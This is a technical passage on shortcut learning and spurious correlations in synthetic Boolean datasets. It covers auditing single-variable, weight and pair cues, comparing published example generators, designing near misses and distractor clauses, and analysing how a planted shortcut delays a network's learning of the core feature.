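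*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a strict standard for datasets that test language understanding, which is that no single feature should carry information about the label. For Boolean inputs with two labels, this means $\Pr(y=1 \mid x_i) = 0.5$ for every $i$. The paper argues that a word such as "amazing" can appear in a negative review, so a model that relies on the word alone has learned something about how people write reviews rather than how words combine.

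One model of biased data collection is rejection sampling. A person draws an example from an unbiased source, where half the examples with feature $x_i$ are positive. If $x_i$ appears with label 0, the person discards the example with probability $r_i$ and draws again. The share of positives among examples with the feature becomes $1/(2-r_i)$. For example, if one in five negative examples with $x_1$ active is rejected from XOR data, 55.6 percent of the remaining examples with $x_1$ active will be positive. Collecting more data in the same way leaves this share unchanged and makes its deviation from 50 percent easier to detect.

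Their test compares the observed share $\hat p$, among the $n$ examples that contain the feature, with the expected share $p_0$:

$$z = \frac{\hat p - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)/n}}$$

With many features, some will have a high $z$ by chance, so Gardner and colleagues apply a Bonferroni correction, which divides the accepted false-alarm rate by the number of features. In SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs with three possible labels, they tested 28,000 words and found many more deviations than earlier methods had suggested. Trained models had learned these deviations. When the input was a single word, a model's probability for "entailment" was on average 14.7 percentage points higher for the words most strongly linked to that label than for the words least linked to it.

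XOR meets this standard under uniform sampling, but $f$ does not. In 20,000 examples of $f$ with evenly split labels, each relevant variable is active about 10,800 times, and 56.8 percent of those examples are positive. That gives $z = 14$, far above the corrected threshold of 3.3 for 20 variables at a 1 percent error rate. The correlation exists because activating $x_1$ helps make $f$ true, not because the data were collected carelessly.

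Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, objects that the standard confuses two properties. A feature is uninformative if its value does not change the probability of the label. The label is invariant to a feature if changing only that feature never changes the label. Neither property implies the other. In XOR, each variable is uninformative on its own, but flipping it always changes the label. Eisenstein's own example has the same structure, combining "is" or "isn't" with a positive or negative adjective.

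A sampling rule can also accidentally make an irrelevant variable predict the label. Suppose the experimenter adds the irrelevant variables $x_{17}$ to $x_{20}$ and removes the weight cue by using only inputs with exactly eight active variables out of 20. If $x_{17}$ is active, 1,820 of the 50,388 possible inputs are positive, or 3.6 percent. If it is inactive, 5,454 of 75,582 are positive, or 7.2 percent. Activating $x_{17}$ halves the chance of a positive label because only seven of the other 19 variables can then be active, instead of eight. Activating the relevant variable $x_1$ raises the chance only from 5.4 to 6.3 percent, so the irrelevant variable is the stronger cue. An irrelevant variable cannot correlate with the label when the experimenter samples every variable independently. *Decision trees are PAC-learnable from most product distributions* (2008) relies on this fact to find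 the variables of a parity, since only the relevant ones correlate with the label under random independent biases.

Eisenstein concludes that single features are uninformative only in very rare circumstances, and that identifying the harmful correlations requires knowledge of the task. In Boolean data, that knowledge is the formula. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, offer two measures that use it. The probability of necessity is how often changing a feature would change the label, among examples that have both the feature and the label. The probability of sufficiency is how often adding the feature would produce the label, among examples that have neither. Under uniform sampling, $x_1$ has a necessity of 37 percent and a sufficiency of 12.5 percent for a positive label of $f$. For $x_{17}$, both are zero, even in the fixed-weight dataset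 where it predicts the label. Joshi and colleagues want a model to ignore features like $x_{17}$, but to use features like $x_1$ in combination with others. In their language experiments, removing a necessary feature from a model's internal representation significantly reduced its performance.

### Balancing too little and too much

Pairs of features can also mislead a model. In *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022) give a training set in which "very good" and "not bad" are positive, and "very bad" and "not good" are negative. Each word appears once with each label, but a model can memorise the four pairs and then get "not very good" wrong. Balancing the pairs as well would remove this cue. In XOR data, however, the label depends entirely on the pair, so balancing pairs would require the input 00 to appear equally often with both labels, leaving nothing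 to learn. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate degree of balancing could remove the cues and keep the signal.

For some Boolean targets, such as a parity of four variables, single variables, pairs and triples are balanced across the two labels, and only the full set of four determines the label. Uniform sampling does not balance $f$ in this way, but another sampling rule can balance its single variables and pairs. Under this rule, each positive example has one full clause and one active variable in each of the other three. Each negative example has three active variables in each of two clauses, one in a third and none in the fourth. The assignment of these counts to clauses and the choice of active variables within each clause are random, and the dataset has equally many examples of each label.

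Every example now has seven active variables, because $4+1+1+1 = 3+3+1+0 = 7$. The squares of these numbers also have the same sum, 19, so each pair of variables is as likely to be active together in positives as in negatives. Base rate, single variables, weight and pairs therefore give no information about the label, while $f$ still matches the label on every example. No model that only adds up scores for single variables and pairs can compute $f$, because it would have to score these positives above these negatives, and their average scores are equal.

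Yet the rule "each of the four clauses has at least one active variable" holds for every positive example and no negative example. This shortcut is 100 percent accurate on the dataset but agrees with $f$ on only 37 percent of the truth table. Balancing all the pairs removed the cues that an experimenter would normally look for but left this rule, which is about as simple as $f$.

### An audit before training

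An experimenter can measure the low-order cues in a few minutes, before training any network:

1. Count the labels. The share of the more common label is the score of a network that ignores its input.
2. For each variable, compare the share of positives when it is active and when it is inactive. Include the irrelevant variables, and test for differences in both directions, since an active variable can also predict "false". The test by Gardner and colleagues looks in one direction only.
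3. Tabulate the share of positives at each Hamming weight and find the most accurate rule that uses the weight alone.
4. Compute the Fourier coefficient of each pair. With 20,000 uniform examples, chance variation is about 0.007, so the coefficient of −0.103 for pairs within a clause of $f$ is unmistakable, and the one for pairs across clauses is lost in the noise.
5. Fit small models that receive only these statistics, such as a lookup table by weight and a linear regression on single variables and products of pairs, and score them on fresh examples.

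The scores below are for $f$ with unlimited data, under uniform sampling and under the pair-balanced rule just described. The audit does not test for the rule in the last row.

| Baseline | Uniform sampling | Pair-balanced sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Always "false" | 77.2% | 50% |
| Best single variable | 77.2% | 50% |
| Hamming weight | 82.3% | 50% |
| Linear regression on single variables and pairs | 92.9% | 50% |
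| "Each clause has an active variable" | 37.3% | 100% |

So on uniform data, a network with 93 percent test accuracy does no better than a model that cannot represent $f$. The right comparison for a network's accuracy is the baseline scores, not 50 percent.

Auditing larger sets of variables soon takes a lot of computation. Twenty variables form 190 pairs, 1,140 triples and 4,845 sets of four, and *Learning Bayesian Network Structure from Correlation-Immune Data* notes that the computation needed to check all subsets grows exponentially with the order of correlation immunity. Because the experimenter knows the formula, it makes more sense to write down specific rival rules, like the one in the last row, and score them directly.

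If an irrelevant variable predicts the label in a large sample, the generator has a flaw that the experimenter should correct. If a relevant variable predicts the label, the experimenter can keep the cue and report the baseline, or weaken the cue by controlling how many variables are active and adding near misses. The experimenter should repeat the audit after any such change, because the change can create a new cue, as holding the weight fixed did with $x_{17}$.

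## Active variables, near misses and distractor clauses

An experimenter can weaken the cues in a uniform sample by building each example around a chosen clause. The experimenter decides how many variables to activate, how close the negatives come to satisfying a clause, and what to activate in the remaining clauses. The variables within a clause of $f$ are interchangeable, and so are the four clauses, so the number of active variables in each clause is usually enough to describe an example. The counts (4,1,1,0), in any order, mean that one clause has all four variables active, two have one each, and one has none.

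### Three published generators

For formulas with four-literal clauses over 32 variables, Adler and colleagues built positive examples in two steps:

1. Pick a clause and activate its four variables.
2. Activate zero to two other variables.

They built negative examples in a similar way:

1. Pick a clause and activate three of its four variables.
2. Activate other variables, leaving the missing one inactive, until four to six are active in total.

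The extra variables in the positives stop a network from learning that a positive example contains only a complete clause. Because each negative contains three of a clause's four variables, a network cannot succeed by checking only part of a clause. Without padding, a near miss would have three active variables and a positive would have at least four, and the padding removes that difference. If the clauses overlap, the padding can complete another clause, so the experimenter has to evaluate the whole formula on every negative.

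Kong and colleagues used formulas like $f$, whose clauses cover all $m$ variables, so their data contain no irrelevant variables. Half of the examples are positive. Their pseudocode makes a positive example as follows:

1. Draw a weight $s$ at random between $m/4$ and $m/4 + m/8$, rounding both fractions down.
2. Pick a clause and activate its four variables.
3. Activate $s-4$ other variables at random.

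For a negative example, a coin toss selects one of two methods:

1. Draw $s$ from the same range.
2. On heads, build an example as if it were positive, then switch off one variable of the filled clause. On tails, activate $s$ variables chosen at random from all $m$.
3. Evaluate the formula. If it is true, discard the example, keep $s$, and return to the coin toss.

The near misses from the first method test whether the network needs every literal. The random negatives from the second add variety, including examples that are far from satisfying any clause. Finally, random jitter replaces each 1 with a number between 3 and 3.5 and each 0 with a number between 0 and 0.5. Kong and colleagues say this is meant to stabilise training and improve generalisation, with inputs large enough for ReLU networks to learn from.

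Despite the jitter, a neuron needs only one threshold to tell whether all four variables in a clause are active. Their values add up to at least 12 if they are, and to at most 11 if one is inactive. The weight can also still be estimated well from the total of all the variables. With 16 variables, the jitter changes this total by about 0.6 (one standard deviation), while activating one more variable raises it by 3 on average.

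The third generator comes from research on unlearning, which tries to remove one piece of knowledge from a trained network and leave the rest intact. Kodama, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability*, treat each clause as one piece of knowledge. The clause they want to remove is the target clause, and the others are control clauses. Their generator follows these rules:

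1. Choose the number of clauses and their size, both between four and eight in the main experiments.
2. Optionally, let some control clauses share variables with the target clause.
3. In every example, activate at least one more variable than a clause contains, and keep the total within a narrow range above that minimum.

The last rule prevents positives in which the target clause is entirely true and every control clause entirely false, so the network has to find the clause among other active variables. They tuned their unlearning methods in a setting with the same structure as $f$. Their description omits the upper end of the range and the method for making the training negatives.

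They also build separate evaluation sets, with 2,000 examples that satisfy only the clause in question and 2,000 that satisfy no clause. Each clause is isolated because a network that has missed one clause can still correctly classify an example that also satisfies another. On the truth table of $f$, 9.5 percent of positive rows satisfy more than one clause.

### Counting only the relevant variables

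Matching examples on total weight does not match them on the number of active relevant variables. If Adler and colleagues' procedure is applied to a formula of two disjoint clauses, eight of the 32 variables are relevant and 24 are irrelevant. Two clauses drawn at random are disjoint 57 percent of the time. A single neuron can compute the rule "true when at least four relevant variables are active" by ignoring the irrelevant inputs.

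The rule is right on every positive example, because a filled clause already provides four active relevant variables. It is right on a negative only if all the padding lands on irrelevant variables. There are 28 places for the padding, and 24 of them are irrelevant. If the number of padding variables (one, two or three) and their positions are uniformly random, the chances are

$$\frac{24}{28} = 85.7\%, \qquad \frac{24 \cdot 23}{28 \cdot 27} = 73.0\%, \qquad \frac{24 \cdot 23 \cdot 22}{28 \cdot 27 \cdot 26} = 61.8\%$$

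These average 73.5 percent, so the rule is right 86.8 percent of the time on a dataset with equal numbers of positives and negatives. On the full truth table of the eight relevant variables, it is right only 48 percent of the time, because it accepts every assignment with four or more active variables, however they are spread over the two clauses.

Adding clauses weakens this shortcut because more of the padding activates relevant variables. With four disjoint clauses, the shortcut scores 68 percent. With eight, all 32 variables are relevant, every example has at least four of them active, and the score drops to 50 percent. Adding clauses to make the task harder therefore also makes the shortcut less accurate, so a drop in test accuracy between two and eight clauses could come from the harder task or the weaker shortcut.

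The irrelevant variables are also correlated with the label. In the two-clause dataset, each is active in 7.1 percent of negatives and 3.6 percent of positives. A near miss has only three active variables from its clause, so it needs one more padding variable than a positive example of the same weight, and most padding variables are irrelevant ones.

Low weights also produce very few distinct examples. The formula $f$ has only 4 positive assignments of weight 4, 48 of weight 5 and 264 of weight 6. If an experimenter draws 10,000 positives and chooses the weight uniformly from these three values, about a third of the dataset will be copies of the four weight-4 strings. A test set drawn the same way will mostly repeat training examples, so a network could pass it by memorising them. Kodama and colleagues' minimum weight excludes those four strings. Kong and colleagues' jitter makes repeated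 inputs numerically different, but they still represent the same assignments.

### What weight matching achieves

If the generator treats all clauses alike and all variables within a clause alike, giving both labels the same average weight is enough to remove every single-variable cue for $f$. Every variable then has the same chance of being active in a positive example. These 16 chances add up to the average weight of the positives, so each equals that average divided by 16. The same is true for the negatives. If both averages are 6, every variable is active in 37.5 percent of the examples with each label.

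A network can still use weight to predict the label when positives and negatives have the same average weight. If all positives have weight 6 and the negatives have weight 4 or 8 equally often, both averages are 6, but weight alone determines the label. The generator therefore has to give both labels the same distribution of weights.

Kong and colleagues' generator meets this condition only in part. It draws the weights of random negatives from the same range as those of positives and keeps the weight when the formula rejects an example, so their weights match. Near misses have lower weights because the pseudocode switches off one variable without switching on another. (The paper's prose instead describes flipping one literal in every clause.) For 16 variables, positives and random negatives have four to six active variables, while near misses have three to five. An example with three active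 variables is always negative, and one with six is positive about two-thirds of the time. The best rule based on weight alone scores 58 percent. In the paper's task with eight clauses and 32 variables, where the range is 8 to 12, the best such rule scores about 55 percent. Switching on a variable in another clause after switching one off would remove this cue.

#### Irrelevant variables need separate matching

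The symmetry argument fails when the input also contains irrelevant variables, because a generator can activate relevant variables more often in one label and irrelevant ones more often in the other while keeping the total number of active variables equal. Suppose the experimenter adds $x_{17}$ to $x_{20}$ to the 16 variables of $f$ and gives every example six active variables. A positive example has a filled clause and two other active variables chosen from the 16 outside that clause, four of which are irrelevant. A negative example has three active variables from one clause and three chosen from the 16 outside it.

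| | Active in positives | Active in negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Each relevant variable | 34.4% | 32.8% |
| Each irrelevant variable | 12.5% | 18.8% |

If $x_{17}$ is active, the label is positive only 40 percent of the time. To remove this imbalance, the generator controls relevant and irrelevant variables separately. It first fixes the number of active relevant variables in the same way for both labels, then sets the irrelevant variables independently of the label. Each variable is then active equally often in positives and negatives.

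#### Shared variables and negations

Sharing variables between clauses, as Kodama and colleagues optionally do, also breaks the symmetry. Take the formula

$$(x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3 \wedge x_4) \vee (x_1 \wedge x_5 \wedge x_6 \wedge x_7)$$

and give every example four active variables. A positive example fills one clause. A negative has three variables of one clause and one variable that belongs only to the other clause. The shared variable $x_1$ is active in every positive but in only 75 percent of negatives, so answering with its value is right 62.5 percent of the time. Here the cue reflects the formula, since $x_1$ really is necessary.

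Random clauses can overlap so much that one becomes redundant. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (2026) draws a new random DNF over 6 to 12 variables for each small training dataset, adds separate spurious variables, and keeps redundant clauses for simplicity. If such a formula contains the clauses $x_1$ and $x_1 \wedge x_2$, an example built around the second clause cannot test whether the network learned it, because $x_1$ alone makes the label true.

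Making a negated literal false raises the weight instead of lowering it. The clause $x_1 \wedge x_2 \wedge x_3 \wedge \neg x_4$ is true with three active variables. Making its first literal false leaves two active, but making its last literal false leaves four. The generator has to compensate for each kind of near miss separately, or the weight will reveal which kind of literal failed.

### What near misses test

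Near misses lower the accuracy of networks that respond to a partly satisfied clause. For example, the rule "true when some clause has at least three active variables" is right on every positive example of $f$ and wrong on every near miss. If half the examples are positive and the rest are near misses, the rule scores 50 percent.

The rule scores much higher when the negatives are random. Among the negative assignments of $f$, 24 percent of those with weight 5 and 44 percent of those with weight 6 contain a clause with three active variables. If a generator used these two weights equally often and drew its negatives at random, the rule would score 83 percent. A dataset description therefore has to specify how the negatives were made as well as their weight range.

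Adding near misses deliberately matters more when clauses are longer. In a uniform sample, 71 percent of the negative examples of $f$ have at least one clause with three of its four variables active. With four disjoint clauses of eight literals, only 12 percent of the negatives have a clause that is one literal short, so a network could treat seven of the eight literals as enough to satisfy a clause and still make few errors.

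The generator also needs to vary which literal is missing. If it always switched off the last variable of the clause, the data would contain no deliberate near miss that lacks $x_1$, and a network that ignored $x_1$ would make few errors as a result.

Even with near misses in the data, a network can add up evidence across pairs of variables. A filled clause contains six pairs of active variables, and a clause with three active variables contains three. In data generated by Adler and colleagues' procedure for $f$, where all 16 variables are relevant, the weight and the single variables give no information. But the rule "at least six pairs of active variables share a clause" scores 99.1 percent. It fails only on negatives with counts (3,3,0,0), which arise when all three padding variables land in the same clause. With Kong and colleagues' procedure and the same formula, the rule scores 99.9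 percent. On the truth table it is right on only 72 percent of the rows, because assignments with many active variables often have six such pairs without a filled clause.

### Distractor clauses at weight six

To make the pair rule fail, the generator has to activate variables in the other clauses, called distractor clauses, in a deliberate pattern. A distractor clause is part of the target formula and would make the label true if all its literals were true. *MotherTree* (2026), a project on training decision trees, uses "distractor" differently in its XOR datasets, to mean an extra input variable that the experimenter adds as a deliberate shortcut. This variable copies the label but is wrong at a chosen rate.

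With six active variables, $f$ has seven possible sets of counts:

| Counts | Label | Assignments | Pairs that share a clause | Untouched clauses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4,2,0,0) | true | 72 | 7 | 2 |
| (4,1,1,0) | true | 192 | 6 | 1 |
| (3,3,0,0) | false | 96 | 6 | 2 |
| (3,2,1,0) | false | 2,304 | 4 | 1 |
| (3,1,1,1) | false | 1,024 | 3 | 0 |
| (2,2,2,0) | false | 864 | 3 | 1 |
| (2,2,1,1) | false | 3,456 | 2 | 0 |

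An untouched clause is one with no active variables. The per-clause counts of active variables (4,1,1,0) and (3,3,0,0) have the same weight and the same number of same-clause pairs. If all positives in a dataset have the first counts and all negatives have the second, then the weight, the single variables and the pairs therefore give no information about the label.

But the number of clauses with an active variable now separates the labels perfectly. It is three in every positive example and two in every negative one, so the rule "true when at least three clauses have an active variable" makes no errors on these examples. The rule agrees with $f$ on only 24 percent of the truth table, because it accepts nearly every assignment.

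At this weight, mixing in other counts cannot fix the problem. Every positive has at least six same-clause pairs and every negative has at most six, so the averages can be equal only if every example has exactly six. That leaves only the two sets of counts, which have different numbers of untouched clauses. The pair-balanced dataset of weight 7 in the previous section has a similar flaw.

Ten active variables allow a closer match. The counts (4,2,2,2) and (3,3,3,1) have the same weight, and both have nine same-clause pairs and no untouched clauses. The rule "every clause has at least two active variables" separates them, and it agrees with $f$ on 69 percent of the truth table. Whenever a dataset uses a single set of counts for each label, some difference between the two sets will separate the labels perfectly.

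It is more useful to mix sets of counts whose cues point in opposite directions. Four such sets exist at weight 9:

| Counts | Label | Pairs that share a clause | Untouched clauses |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4,3,1,1) | true | 9 | 0 |
| (4,3,2,0) | true | 10 | 1 |
| (3,3,3,0) | false | 9 | 1 |
| (3,2,2,2) | false | 6 | 0 |

If the generator uses the four sets equally often, half the positives and half the negatives have an untouched clause, so having one no longer helps predict the label. The number of same-clause pairs still helps somewhat, but no rule based on it can exceed 75 percent accuracy, because a count of nine occurs equally often with both labels. Inputs with counts (3,3,3,0) also test for the fault in the hand-built network from the first section, whose bias of −2.8 let three nearly filled clauses push the output over the threshold.

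The rule "exactly two clauses have at least three active variables" still classifies all four of these sets perfectly. It is more complicated than the earlier shortcuts, but an experimenter who used only these sets would have no evidence that the network had learned $f$ rather than this rule.

### A recommended generator

The generator below, written for $f$ with the four irrelevant variables $x_{17}$ to $x_{20}$, combines the four designed sets with a broad sample of other assignments at matched weights. Before generating any data, the experimenter randomly divides the 65,536 assignments of the relevant variables into a training split and a test split.

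```
EXAMPLE(y, split):
    part   ← "broad" or "designed", with equal probability
    r      ← random integer from 6 to 10
    counts ← if y is true:  (4,3,1,1) or (4,3,2,0), with equal probability
             if y is false: (3,3,3,0) or (3,2,2,2), with equal probability

    repeat:
        set x1 ... x16 to 0
        if part is "broad":
            activate r random variables among x1 ... x16
        else:
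            assign the four counts to the four clauses in random order
            in each clause, activate that many random variables
    until f(x) = y and (x1 ... x16) is in split

    activate each of x17 ... x20 with probability 1/2
    return x, y

Call EXAMPLE equally often with y = true and y = false.
```

The position of the line that draws `r` matters because higher weights satisfy $f$ more often. If the loop drew a new weight after each rejection, the positives in the broad part would average 9.0 active relevant variables and the negatives 7.7, and a rule based on weight alone would score 71 percent on that part. Drawing the weight once and keeping it through rejections, as Kong and colleagues do for their negatives, avoids this difference.

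The split depends only on the relevant variables. Otherwise a test example could be a training example with different values for $x_{17}$ to $x_{20}$, and a network could classify it correctly by memorization. This matters most for examples with counts (3,3,3,0), which make up an eighth of the dataset but cover only 256 assignments of the relevant variables. A random split also creates small imbalances, so the experimenter should run the audit on the finished training set.

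The remaining cues have these scores, assuming unlimited data and ignoring the imbalances from the split:

| Rule | Broad part | Designed part | Whole dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any single variable | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Number of active relevant variables | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| True if some clause has at least three active variables | 60% | 50% | 55% |
| True if some clause is untouched | 66% | 50% | 58% |
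| True if exactly two clauses have at least three active variables | 47% | 100% | 74% |
| True if same-clause pairs number at least $r-1$ | 95% | 75% | 85% |

In the last rule, $r$ is the number of active relevant variables. No rule that uses only $r$ and the number of same-clause pairs exceeds 85 percent accuracy on this dataset, so that is the baseline for a network. With the broad part alone, the baseline would have been 95 percent, even though that part's weights match exactly. A network could have scored perfectly on the designed part alone without learning $f$.

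A rule that combines several of these statistics could score higher than any row of the table. The experimenter can change the balance between the two parts to weaken a particular rule, but each change also affects the other rules' scores. For example, if all the designed negatives used the counts (3,3,3,0), the rule "true if every clause is touched" would be right on 75 percent of the designed part.

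The generator covers only rows with 6 to 10 active relevant variables, which make up 79 percent of the truth table, so the network gets no examples of the other 13,770 rows. Widening the range would cover more rows, but exact weight matching is possible only from 4 to 12 active relevant variables, because $f$ is always false below that range and always true above it. For a formula with different clauses, the experimenter has to list the possible counts again, choose new designed sets and recompute the scores.

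## Training with a shortcut planted on purpose

The generators described so far weaken the cues that compete with the target formula. An experimenter can also add one competing cue of known strength and measure how much the network relies on it. Qiu, Kuang and Goel (2024), in *Complexity Matters*, built a dataset for this purpose from two Boolean functions on separate variables. One function, the core feature, determines the label, and the other, the spurious feature, tends to agree with the label.

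### Building the dataset

The input has $c$ core variables, $s$ spurious variables and $u$ irrelevant ones. The core function $f_c$ depends only on the core variables, the spurious function $f_s$ depends only on the spurious variables, and each is true on half of its assignments. The label is always $f_c$. To draw an example, the experimenter tosses a biased coin that lands heads with probability $\lambda$:

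1. On heads, draw uniformly from the assignments where $f_c$ and $f_s$ agree ($D_{\text{same}}$).
2. On tails, draw uniformly from the assignments where they disagree ($D_{\text{diff}}$).

The training distribution is therefore

$$D_\lambda = \lambda\, D_{\text{same}} + (1-\lambda)\, D_{\text{diff}}$$

At $\lambda = 0.5$ this is uniform sampling, and the spurious feature is useless. At $\lambda = 1$ the two functions agree on every example, so nothing in the data favors the core feature.

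For a small example, let the core feature be the XOR of $x_1$ and $x_2$, let the spurious feature be $x_3$, and leave $x_4$ irrelevant. With $\lambda = 0.9$, the examples divide as follows:

| $x_1, x_2$ | Label | Agreeing $x_3$ | Share of data | Disagreeing $x_3$ | Share of data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 22.5% | 1 | 2.5% |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 1 | 22.5% | 0 | 2.5% |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 1 | 22.5% | 0 | 2.5% |
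| 1, 1 | 0 | 0 | 22.5% | 1 | 2.5% |

Out of 10,000 examples, $x_3$ matches the label in about 9,000, which form the majority group, and differs from it in about 1,000, which form the minority group. Using the value of $x_3$ as the answer is therefore right 90 percent of the time, compared with half the time for $x_1$, $x_2$ or $x_4$.

The core variables stay uniformly distributed when the shortcut is planted. Qiu and colleagues also calculate how well each parity predicts the label, measured as before by agreement minus disagreement. For a set $S$ of core variables, the value is $\hat f_c(S)$, as under uniform sampling. For a set of spurious variables it is $(2\lambda-1)\hat f_s(S)$, and for every other non-empty set it is zero. In the small example, $\{x_1,x_2\}$ has the value 1 and $\{x_3\}$ has 0.8. If the shortcut were a parity of four variables, the full set of four would be the only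 set of spurious variables with a non-zero value. An audit of single variables and pairs would then miss the shortcut, even though it predicts the label correctly 90 percent of the time.

Qiu and colleagues use parities and staircase functions for both features. The degree of a staircase is its number of steps. A sum of zero counts as true, so a staircase of even degree is true on more than half of assignments (60 percent at degree 14).

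### Core, spurious and decoded correlation

The core correlation is the share of uniformly random assignments on which the network agrees with $f_c$, minus the share on which it disagrees. The spurious correlation is the same quantity for $f_s$. Uniform sampling draws both groups equally often, so if the network's accuracy is $a$ on the majority group and $b$ on the minority group,

$$\text{core correlation} = a + b - 1, \qquad \text{spurious correlation} = a - b$$

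A network that answers with $x_3$ has $a = 1$ and $b = 0$, so its core correlation is 0 and its spurious correlation is 1. A perfect network has a core correlation of 1 and a spurious correlation of 0. The two correlations add up to at most 1. If a network makes no mistakes on the majority group, its core correlation equals its accuracy on the minority group.

A network can also compute a feature in its hidden neurons but make little use of it in its answers. To detect this, Qiu and colleagues keep the hidden layers fixed and replace the output weights with new ones fitted by logistic regression, a linear method for predicting a yes/no label. They fit the weights on up to 2,000 examples in which $f_c$ and $f_s$ agree as often as they disagree, then score the refitted network on other balanced examples. Fitting the weights to $f_c$ gives the decoded core correlation, and fitting them to $f_s$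 gives the decoded spurious correlation. Both can be close to 1 at once because each has its own set of output weights.

If the shortcut is a single input variable, logistic regression may recover much of it from random hidden neurons, so a high decoded correlation does not always mean that training created the feature. The decoded correlation for an untrained network is a useful baseline.

### How the shortcut delays the core feature

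The main experiments train a network with one hidden layer of 100 neurons by stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which computes each update from a small batch of examples. Every batch contains new examples, so the network cannot succeed by memorising. In one experiment, the shortcut is a parity of 4 variables and the core feature is a parity of 10. In another, the features are staircases of degree 7 and 14. Both use $\lambda = 0.9$.

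With parities, the network's correlation with the spurious feature rose sharply early in training, and its correlation with the core feature rose only later. With staircases, the network learned parts of both features at the same time.

The formula for the parity values explains much of this difference. A staircase has a predictive first step, which a parity lacks. In the staircase experiment, the value is 0.25 for the first spurious variable and 0.21 for the first core variable, so training pushes the network toward both almost equally.

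For parities, Qiu and colleagues also derive the first gradient step. With 21 inputs, their formula gives a step for each spurious variable about 16 times as large as the step for each core variable, when both are measured relative to the irrelevant variables.

The measure of delay was the number of epochs (blocks of 10,000 examples) a network needed to reach a core correlation of 0.95. Simpler shortcuts caused longer delays, but even a shortcut almost as complex as the core feature slowed learning noticeably. The shortcut's strength made little difference up to about $\lambda = 0.8$, above which training time rose steeply.

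A short calculation shows where a delay of this shape can come from. Suppose part of the network has fully learned the shortcut and the rest still outputs roughly zero. The best such network gives the shortcut's answer a probability of $\lambda$. Under the usual loss for yes/no labels, each example pulls on the weights in proportion to the probability that the network gives to the wrong label. At $\lambda = 0.9$:

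- Majority examples make up 0.9 of the data and pull with strength 0.1, which contributes 0.09.
- Minority examples make up 0.1 of the data and pull with strength 0.9, which also contributes 0.09.

For the shortcut these two pulls point in opposite directions and cancel, so it stops growing. For the core feature they point the same way and add up to 0.18. Without a shortcut, every example would pull with strength 0.5. The core feature therefore receives 36 percent of its normal gradient, and in general a fraction

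$$\frac{2\lambda(1-\lambda)}{1/2} = 4\lambda(1-\lambda)$$

This fraction is 0.96 at $\lambda = 0.6$, 0.64 at 0.8 and 0.04 at 0.99. It stays above zero for any $\lambda$ below 1, so the network can still learn the core feature eventually.

Qiu and colleagues also suggest that the threshold arises because the shortcut has the larger initial gradient only when $\lambda$ is above a certain value. But their formula gives a value of about 0.52 for parities of 4 and 10 variables, so this cannot be the main reason for a threshold near 0.8.

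The delay is more harmful when the data are limited. On fixed datasets of 20,000 examples, many of the parity networks finished training with a low core correlation. The final result also depended heavily on the random starting weights.

### Separate neurons, and a shortcut that remains

Qiu and colleagues then looked at the weights of individual neurons. Late in training, the hidden neurons had split into two groups, one with larger weights on the spurious variables and one, the core neurons, with larger weights on the core variables. Almost all the neurons that learned the shortcut early kept it, and the core neurons came from those that had not learned it early. A four-layer network trained on staircases showed the same split, and core neurons in one layer received their input mainly from core neurons in the layer below.

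The shortcut neurons also remained after the network had learned the core feature. With a strong shortcut, the decoded spurious correlation stayed high through long training, even with a penalty on large weights. But at $\lambda = 0.6$, this correlation fell as the network came to rely mainly on the core feature.

The loss function helps to explain why the shortcut remains. Let the network's output be $\gamma_c f_c + \gamma_s f_s$, with both functions written as +1 or −1, so that $\gamma_c$ and $\gamma_s$ are the strengths of the two features. With $\phi(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, the average loss is

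$$L = -\lambda \log \phi(\gamma_c + \gamma_s) - (1-\lambda)\log\phi(\gamma_c - \gamma_s)$$

Before the network learns the core feature ($\gamma_c = 0$), the best $\gamma_s$ is $\log\frac{\lambda}{1-\lambda}$, or 2.2 at $\lambda = 0.9$. Qiu and colleagues state that it tends to zero as $\gamma_c$ goes to infinity. But for any large finite $\gamma_c$, the value that minimises the formula is about half the starting value, or 1.1. The shortcut still lowers the loss slightly, because it raises the network's confidence on the 90 percent of examples where it agrees with the label. With $\gamma_c = 15$ and $\gamma_s = 1.1$, the network answers every input correctly, so it can have a perfect core correlation while the shortcut is still active inside it.

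A similar effect occurs outside Boolean data. In *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, Lim, Kim and Moon (2026) prove that linear networks trained on clustered data learn the features of larger clusters faster, and that these features keep more influence after training.

### Why retraining the last layer helps

Last-layer retraining repairs a biased network with the same procedure used to measure the decoded core correlation. The experimenter trains a network on the biased data, then refits only its output weights on balanced data. Balanced data have $\lambda = 0.5$, so the best $\gamma_s$ is $\log 1 = 0$. Because the two features occupy mostly separate neurons, the new output weights can switch off the shortcut's neurons and keep using the core feature's neurons.

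The average size of the output weights shows this happening:

| | Parity: core | Parity: spurious | Staircase: core | Staircase: spurious |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before retraining | 1.53 | 0.97 | 1.38 | 0.77 |
| Retrained on biased data | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.08 |
| Retrained on balanced data | 0.57 | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.01 |

All the weights shrink, but the spurious ones shrink far more. In the parity network, the ratio of core to spurious weights rises from 1.6 to 57. Retraining on the original biased data with a heavy penalty on large weights also raises the ratio, to 3.6.

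The improvement was greatest early in training, when the hidden layer already contained some of the core feature but the output still relied on the shortcut. Retraining cannot add a core feature that the hidden layer lacks, and it requires examples where the shortcut is known to fail. These are easy to generate in a synthetic dataset, but in real data someone has to identify them.

### Methods that expect the shortcut to come first

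Several debiasing methods try to find the minority examples automatically. Just Train Twice, as Qiu and colleagues describe it, trains a first network briefly and treats the examples it misclassifies as the minority group. It then trains a second network that gives those examples more weight. In the small example, a first network that had learned exactly $x_3$ would misclassify all 1,000 minority examples and no others, so the method would identify the minority group exactly.

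Suppose the first network has learned a bit of both features and misclassifies 600 minority examples and 600 majority examples. The method would flag all 1,200, only half of which belong to the minority. Qiu and colleagues score these guesses by the Jaccard index, which is the number of correctly flagged examples divided by the number that are flagged, in the minority, or both. Here it would be $600/1{,}600 = 0.375$.

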